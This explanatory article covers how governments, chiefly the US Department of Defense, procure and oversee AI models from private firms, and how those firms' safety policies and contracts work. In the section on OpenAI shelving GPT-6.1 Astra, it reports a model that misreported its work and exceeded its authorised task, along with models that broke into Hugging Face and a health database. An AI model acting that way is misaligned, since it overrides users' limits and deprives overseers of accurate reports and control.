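# Government oversight of AI models supplied by private firms under their own safety policies

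## How governments come to use AI models they did not build

Government agencies now do part of their work with artificial intelligence that private companies train and own. Officials use it to summarise documents, write software, analyse intelligence and plan military operations. The companies also write rules that list the uses they forbid and state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Oversight of these systems includes how a government checks what it buys, and how courts, legislators and the public check what the government does with it.

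Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from one dispute. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. Anthropic sued, and its request for a rehearing in one of the two cases was still pending in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The litigation produced sworn descriptions of how a commercial model reaches a military user, many of which appear among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

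### Models, weights and agents

Most of the systems at issue are large language models. Such a model converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and calculates a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. A program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, uses "frontier" for the most advanced general-purpose models.

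Training sets the model's weights. The developer, meaning the firm that trains the model, first has it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the fragment that really came next scores higher. Further rounds adjust the same weights so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. A refusal learned this way, called a trained-in refusal, has no line of code of its own that a customer could delete. The weights do not change after training ends, and the model does not learn from the people who use it. Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one, rather than update it as a firm updates ordinary software.

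Nearly everything a customer can adjust is outside the model's weights. An agency or its contractor can write standing instructions that precede every question, connect the model to a store of documents, add filters and decide which staff get accounts. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported that the US Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, answers from a curated collection of approved procedures and took less than three months to develop. Some customers can also train a model further on their own material, if the developer offers the service or they hold the weights themselves.

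A model's behavior depends as much on the version as on the settings, so two agencies that both use Claude may have bought products that behave differently. Anthropic protects its commercial Claude through training, software that monitors for harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. National-security customers get separate models called Claude Gov. For these models, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and the usage policy is a contractual promise with no technical enforcement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version it was using refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to enable the agency's use.

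On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. The model writes a request, such as to search a database or run code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is done. A Pentagon team working with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that, according to the team's leader, cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. What an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions, which the model's developer often does not choose, while its judgement comes from weights that the agency did not train. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that such models can depart from the aims of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

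### One purchase, from developer to desk

In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to provide Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. The arrangement includes every role in the usual supply chain.

Anthropic, the developer, trains and tests the model, writes the usage policy and licenses the model to its partners. It knows more than anyone else about how the model was made, but very little about what happens next, because its part in deploying models on Department of Defense systems ends when it hands them over to the Department or a prime contractor, and it cannot view the Department's prompts.

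AWS, the cloud host, supplies the computers and SageMaker, the managed service through which the model runs. To handle secret data, the host needs accreditation from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which few companies hold. The host's machines process every prompt and answer, but contracts and security rules determine whether its employees may see them. Cloud providers also test each new Claude model before the Department approves it for operational use.

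Palantir is the contractor that signs with the government. Its AI Platform connects the model to the agency's data and provides them as a working product. The Department's platform partners agree to Anthropic's usage policy, so the developer's limits on use apply to the contractor, and to the agency only through the contractor's terms. A contractor knows how it built the product and which data it connected, but whether it can read what officials type depends on the installation.

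The agency signs an agreement with the contractor and does not need one with the developer. The agency decides who may use the product and for what. It can also run its own evaluations. For example, the Department gives each new Claude model prompts that imitate real tasks and compares the answers with earlier results and with human responses. The agency has no comparable insight into how the developer trained the model.

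The official who uses the model normally signs only the agency's rules for staff. They see a question box and an answer inside a Palantir product, and may not know which version of which model produced the answer.

So the developer knows how the model was made but not what it is used for, while the agency knows the use but much less about how the model was made. Agencies have a reason to keep their uses from the developer, because an outsider who read the model's answers could learn more than one who stole a file. Garrett Lee, who sells security products to governments for Broadcom, described a hypothetical military system that reads maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected, and infers which units will soon be unfit to fight. MeriTalk quoted Lee as saying that no single document held that assessment.

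The chain can be shorter. A developer may sell directly and so be the contractor too. Whose terms govern the sale depends on the legal route, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, sets out the common ones in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

| Route | What the agency does | Whose terms come first |
|---|---|---|
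| Commercial purchase (Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation) | Buys what the firm already sells on the open market | The seller's, usage policy included; wider rights need the seller's consent |
| Licence upgrade | Adds an AI feature to software it already rents, such as Microsoft Copilot | Those of the existing agreement |
| General Services Administration (GSA) schedule | Orders from a government-wide master contract | Those the GSA negotiated; the ordering agency can change little |
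| Negotiated procurement (Part 15) | Bargains over tailored terms | Whatever the two sides agree, at the cost of time |
| Other transaction | Signs a flexible agreement outside the Regulation, often for prototypes | Whatever the two sides agree |

An agency in a hurry tends to avoid Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers negotiated contracts. On most of the faster routes, the agency starts from a document that someone else drafted. The exception is the "other transaction", a type of agreement that is generally exempt from the regulation.

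### Four ways to deliver a model

The delivery mode determines where the model runs and who holds the weights. In the simplest mode, the model runs on the developer's own servers. The customer sends prompts over a network and receives answers, and the weights stay with the developer. OpenAI described its 2026 agreement with the Department of Defense as cloud-only, with OpenAI keeping "full discretion" over the filters that monitor use.

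A government can use a model through a third party's cloud. A company such as Amazon hosts the model in its data centre under an agreement with the developer. The government's account is with the cloud company, and the developer usually sees less of the traffic than it would on its own service.

A copy of the model runs on the government's closed network, on machines cut off from the public internet and approved for sensitive or classified work. The government does not have to own those machines. For example, Palantir's environment for secret data ran with AWS's support. This mode therefore differs from an ordinary cloud mainly in who can access the computers.

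The last mode is public download. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, and an agency can copy them and run the model without telling anyone.

A government can obtain the same model in several of these ways. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that an October 2026 agreement with the GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, lets public bodies get Claude directly from Anthropic, from resellers or, as the rollout proceeds, from the large cloud platforms. How a government obtains a model also largely determines who can change or withdraw it after delivery.

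### How much governments now rely on them

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The money was for agents that would carry out multi-step work across military missions. The office called its approach "commercial-first", and its staff were already supplying models through existing platforms such as Maven Smart System. (In November 2026 the Department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order that agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explained.)

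According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Claude was by March 2026 the Department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems, though Anthropic had an interest in showing how much the Department valued its product. The dependence on one supplier did not last. On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. The list includes both AI developers and firms better known for chips or hosting, as well as a start-up, Reflection, that DW described as a maker of open-source AI. The networks are Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the tier above. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking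 Defense (2026) that some of the companies were still settling the details when the agreements were announced.

Everyday use has grown faster still. The Department opened GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, in December 2025 and counted 1.3 million users after five months. By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September the Department began giving 3 million military and civilian staff access to ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini, though not all of them will necessarily use the tools (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*). Outside defence, Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude.

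The sums are small compared with the rest of the business. Anthropic's $200 million ceiling over two years comes to at most $100 million a year, under 1 percent of the $14 billion annual revenue rate that the company reported in February 2026. That rate had passed $47 billion by May. Harris and Cho found just one contract under Anthropic's name in the government's public spending database, a State Department award of $18,960. Purchases through contractors and resellers probably account for much of the gap, so the database is a poor guide to which models the government uses. Integration can also cost more than the models. In July 2026 the Department gave the consultancy Accenture's federal arm an $821 million order for work on its War Data Platform, slightly more than the four 2025 ceilings combined.

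The British Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, an American contractor, writes Rosen in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. An American decision to exclude Anthropic could therefore disrupt British systems, and Rosen asks who would pay to remove the model and whether allies could lawfully keep using it in shared programmes. Even so, Britain is trying to speed up its purchases of military AI. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, examines these efforts alongside those of Ukraine and the United States, while the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* addresses governments in general.

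### Checking the supplier, checking the government

To some people, "oversight" of government AI means the government's ability to check whether a model does what its supplier claims and whether the supplier could tamper with it. These checks require skilled buyers, and *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are reducing the staff who would do them. The Pentagon is also still working out how commercial AI and cloud firms should gain authorisation on classified networks, and how vendors might access customer data there. It ordered a study of both questions in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

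Others ask whether anyone can oversee how the government uses AI models. If an agency used a model to watch the country's own citizens or to choose targets, a legislator, a judge or the developer would need some way of finding out. Rosen points out that OpenAI and the Department negotiated their safeguards in private, without congressional oversight, and have not released the full contract.

A closed network that shuts out the developer gives a government good protection against possible interference by the supplier, but it also prevents the developer from noticing breaches of its own usage policy.

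### Buying is not regulating

A firm can avoid a government buyer's conditions by choosing not to sell to it, but a regulator's rule binds every firm it covers, whoever the firm's customers are. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered that the Department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. A developer could avoid that term by giving up the business, but not the export controls that the Department of Commerce used in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers until the Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

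Governing through purchases is still defensible. The Lieber Institute article argues that a buyer can turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements early enough to influence a system's design, whereas a legal review of a weapon assesses whether its use would be lawful. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) calls the American version "regulation by contract" and judges it flexible but profoundly inadequate.

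The first argument applies better to fighter aircraft than to language models. A government that is a product's main customer can dictate its design, but frontier developers earn most of their money elsewhere, and the commercial purchasing rules discourage agencies from asking for more than other customers get. The Department has bargaining power over which uses a developer permits, as its agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies suggest. It has much less over how a developer trains a model that millions of other people also use, and the terms it wins in its own contract don't protect people served under other contracts.

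## Safety policies that companies write for themselves

A government buyer has little say over how a developer trains and tests a model, so it depends heavily on rules the developer wrote. These rules appear in usage policies, which restrict the customer; safety frameworks, which describe what the developer will do about dangerous abilities; and behaviour documents, which describe how the model should act.

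### Three kinds of document

Customers must accept the usage policy to use the service and can lose access if they break it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", so an agency needs OpenAI's consent before it starts such work. OpenAI may also exempt a partner from some of the other prohibitions, but only for the use and under the conditions it has approved.

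A safety framework puts no limits on customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, sets out when Anthropic would delay developing and releasing a model. It would do so if it had built, or was about to build, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress) and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

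Developers train their models to follow a behaviour document, which is one source of the refusals that models learn in training. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The Model Spec ranks its rules, so that nobody who uses the model can override a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* points out that the October revision moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level to user level. That may change little in practice, given what users could already authorise.

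| | Usage policy (OpenAI) | Safety framework (Anthropic) | Behaviour document (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example clause | National-security use needs OpenAI's approval | Anthropic delays a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead and cannot show that the risk is contained | The model controls and reports side effects unless the user overrides this |
| Who wrote it | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
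| Who can change it | OpenAI, which gave 30 days' notice of the current version | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the new text may appear on the day it takes effect | OpenAI |
| Who judges a breach | OpenAI, which also hears appeals | Anthropic's own officers; an outside reviewer checks procedure about once a year | OpenAI, through its own tests |

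Anthropic's board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, before changing the framework. Even so, every company in the table can rewrite its own rules and decides whether anyone has broken them.

An agency can learn fairly exactly from the usage policy what could make it lose access. The Model Spec is a much weaker guide to what the product will do, because OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

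### How a safety framework works

A developer names an ability it considers dangerous, tests the model for it, adds safeguards if the tests cannot rule it out, and then decides whether to release the model.

A threshold is a dangerous ability described precisely enough to test for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the third tier if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's separate voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, calls a similar level "Critical".

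These thresholds concern very large harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Safety frameworks offer little help to an agency worried that a model will wrongly refuse someone a benefit or misread an intelligence report.

Testing usually starts with quick automated exercises that imitate the dangerous task. A poor result can help rule out the ability, but a good one does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound, since someone with better tools might get the same model to do more. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but Anthropic (2026) reported that the results were ambiguous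 and that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

When unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, both companies have acted as if it had. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more testing, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, the first time it had given a model that rating.

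The safeguards a model needs depend on which risk threshold it reaches. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate protection before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for one at the higher "Critical" level. For Astra, this meant isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. Anthropic's standard protections against chemical and biological misuse, known as ASL-3, include programs that screen prompts and answers, exemptions for vetted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the screening, and security controls on the weights.

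Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make that decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It defines the harm in numbers but gives no figure for how probable that harm must be to count as unacceptable, so an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the rule.

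Some thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic has one for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, and the second of its two criteria is a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, which is a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, so that it would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the revision means that AI could be doing much of the research before the second criterion applied.

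### What can turn a promise into a duty

The main instrument in the United States so far is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026. The state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide what it contains. As Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before they deploy a powerful new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eleven minutes of revenue for Anthropic at the $47 billion annual rate it had passed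 by May.

Developers have responded by writing two documents each. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would meet its duties under SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI similarly separated its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework. This lets a company describe ambitions that go beyond the law without risking a fine for missing them, but it may also leave the better-known document unenforceable.

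A company's compliance framework and its voluntary safety policy can cover different dangers. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, but Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2026 rewrite of the company's voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, removed them. An official who reads only the voluntary policy would get a wrong idea of what Anthropic tests for.

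New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress could override both state laws with a federal one. Anthropic argues that it should not do this unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

In the European Union, the duty comes from the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out a way to comply, or show by other means that they meet the Act. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in turnover, 3 percent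 would be about $1.4 billion, a far stronger deterrent than California's fines. OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for following the code. OpenAI also commits to revising its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

None of these laws gives a government customer a claim of its own, but a contract can. An agency could attach a developer's safety framework to its agreement, so that a breach of the framework would also breach the contract. It would need to specify the version, because a clause that refers to the framework "as amended" lets the developer change what it promised. This works less well if the agency buys through a reseller, which has no control over how the developer tests its models.

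Laws against false statements can also be used to enforce these policies. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the False Claims Act penalises suppliers that knowingly obtain government money through false claims. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a published framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could be liable under any of these laws if it claimed to have run a test it never ran, but probably not if it openly announced a change of plan. It can reduce its legal risk further by promising less. Anthropic, for example, publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements and stresses that its goals "are not hard commitments".

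### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a complete rewrite that removed this language. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarised a TIME report.

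Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in remarks quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited the uncertainty of its tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that the highest of its security levels for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

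The rewrite kept the protections already in place but weakened the promise of stronger ones later. For instance, security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry rather than one of Anthropic's own commitments. That change matters to a defence ministry that uses Claude. The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It did not alter Anthropic's usage policy.

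Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments are worth much. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the rewritten policy but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that a footnote in the second version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They still fault the company for letting people believe that the commitment was binding, and they worry that other developers will weaken their promises without adopting anything like the Risk Reports.

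They are probably right that withdrawing the commitment openly was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have kept. But the escape clause does not help Anthropic's case much, because it shows that the commitment was weaker than it looked in 2025, when a government reading the headline version might have relied on it. Anthropic had written in December that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices. The law did not prevent this change, because the pause commitment was in the voluntary document and Anthropic announced its removal publicly.

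### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Seven months later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model in the Astra line that it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

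OpenAI's decision to cancel a model's launch is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a real setback to meet its own standard. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but cancelled the day before its annual developer conference. No public report suggests that a regulator or a customer forced the decision.

The case is less reassuring about written policies. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* noted that the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them. An outsider who does not know the tests or the pass mark cannot tell how far short the model fell or whether OpenAI would treat the next one the same way. OpenAI had also disclosed in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press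 Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing a major training run. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these guidelines.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to be strict. Its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and another had accessed an Australian health database. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so in this case strict safety rules largely served OpenAI's commercial interest. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that mainly endangered other people.

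OpenAI has since described the decision as part of a wider change. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company wrote that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and that this slows its releases. How well this works depends largely on who judges the evidence inside the company, which outsiders can find hard to establish. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

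### Whether developers keep their own rules

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and publicly reported four shortcomings, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

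Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and nothing in its description suggests otherwise. It responded to three of them by changing the policy, in one case lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. This was sensible, since rushing tests makes them worse. But a company will tend to have a good compliance record if it can relax the requirements it misses.

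The review was also a self-assessment without scores, so a government cannot use it to compare Anthropic with another supplier. Anthropic has since committed to an outside review about once a year. The reviewer will check whether the company followed its main procedures but will not judge whether the outcomes were safe.

### Should firms write the rules?

Developers know their models best and can test versions that nobody else has. An official writing a threshold for biological risk would face the same ambiguity that Anthropic's own specialists could not resolve, and would have less information. But the government knows more about some dangers. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and the best protection for model weights may require help from intelligence agencies. Expertise in measuring a risk also does not entitle a company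 to decide how much of it the public should bear.

The other argument in the developers' favour is that they can act faster than legislators. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. California needed two attempts to pass a narrow law, and New York's is not yet in force. OpenAI wants to develop standards with other laboratories now, "with or without government support". But a law can make technical rules binding and still leave developers to write them. California's SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework at any time, as long as it follows the current version and publishes each new one with its reasons for the change.

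Developers have a conflict of interest, because the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough run a company that earns money by releasing it. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy made this worse by giving the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic has responded with internal checks. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the Trust can demand an outside review. These checks are useful, and what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that safety staff can win an argument. But unless the Trust demands one, an outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model is highly capable and its own officers, board or Trust also judge that the public report omits important information.

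The more serious objection for a government that has to plan around these documents is that companies can amend them. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that in 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Another critique from that year, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the document "isn’t much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance. The companies can fairly reply that a rule nobody can change will be broken or evaded as the technology changes. That justifies changing the rules, but it does not explain why a company should be able to change them alone or without advance notice.

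Anthropic writes in its current safety policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is adequate. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further and proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Developers would still do most of the testing and write most of the safety case, but they would no longer make the final decision on whether it was adequate.

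## Who decides what a supplied model may be used for

A developer's usage policy limits a government customer only if a contract requires the customer to accept it. The Department of Defense had accepted such limits on Claude since it began using the model. In late 2025 the department started demanding contracts without them, and the dispute centered on the wording of the clause that sets out what the customer may do with the model.

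### Three ways to write the clause

A supplier can list the uses it forbids. Anthropic's list was shorter for Department of Defense work than for commercial customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 Anthropic allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Both prohibitions went further than the law. No US statute then banned autonomous weapons in general, and the government could lawfully collect and analyse a good deal of information about Americans.

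The government can instead insist on any use the law permits. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every one of the Department's AI services contracts. Tillipman points out that Hegseth also told the Department to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" on lawful military work, and those constraints could include limits built into the model. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the permitted uses expand if Congress or the Department loosens a rule.

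One compromise is to permit all lawful uses and name particular laws and policies that the customer must follow. OpenAI did this in its 27 February 2026 agreement with the Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces the main clauses.

| Form of clause | Example | What it forbids that the law allows | If the law changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's prohibitions | Anthropic's policy for Department of Defense work | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | The prohibitions stay |
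| Any lawful use | Hegseth's January memorandum | Nothing | The permission changes with it |
| Lawful use with named laws and policies | OpenAI's agreement | Very little at first; since 2 March, deliberate monitoring of Americans with bought data | OpenAI maintains that the old standards still apply |

### What OpenAI's clauses add to the law

OpenAI announced three "red lines", one of which was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract clause is narrower and bars the Department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy already requires human control.

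The clause on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense refers to Directive 3000.09. The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve the development and, later, the fielding of most autonomous weapons. The clause therefore forbids almost nothing new, but it makes a breach of the Department's policy a breach of contract too, and OpenAI could respond by terminating the agreement. The clauses on high-stakes decisions and domestic law enforcement work the same way, by referring to rules that already bind the Department.

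The original surveillance clause was weaker still. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", which could permit monitoring under some constraint, and the Department could argue that records sold by data brokers are not private. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had been "rushed", and on 2 March the company announced new wording.

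Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment adds that the Department understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal information bought commercially. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

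Tillipman objects that the prohibition opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which suggests that it goes only as far as the Department's reading of those laws, and that "intentionally" could excuse surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. The second sentence partly answers the first objection, because it names the purchase of data, which is generally legal, and so is hard to read as merely restating the law. It does not address by-products. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign agent's contacts and received profiles of several hundred Americans, the Department could say that it had not set out to monitor any of them.

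OpenAI also maintains that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), by the co-founders of Virgil Law, addressed this claim within days. The published wording supports the claim only in part. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version. But the years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" just identify the statutes, both of which Congress has amended many times. The restriction on directing autonomous weapons refers to law, regulation and policy without giving a date. The unpublished part of the agreement may settle the question. Tillipman thinks nobody outside can judge how the freeze would work without the full text.

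In practice the Department interprets these clauses first, when it uses the model, and a contractor that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. OpenAI relies more on its own filters and cleared staff than on the clauses' wording, though Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

### What other developers accepted

Less is known about the other developers' terms. In February the Department was pressing four leading laboratories to allow use for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic was refusing, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The phrase "lawful operational use", which the Department applied to all eight of its May agreements, does not rule out further conditions. OpenAI's February agreement also opened with a broad phrase, "all lawful purposes", and then named particular laws. OpenAI had asked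 the Department to offer the same terms to every laboratory.

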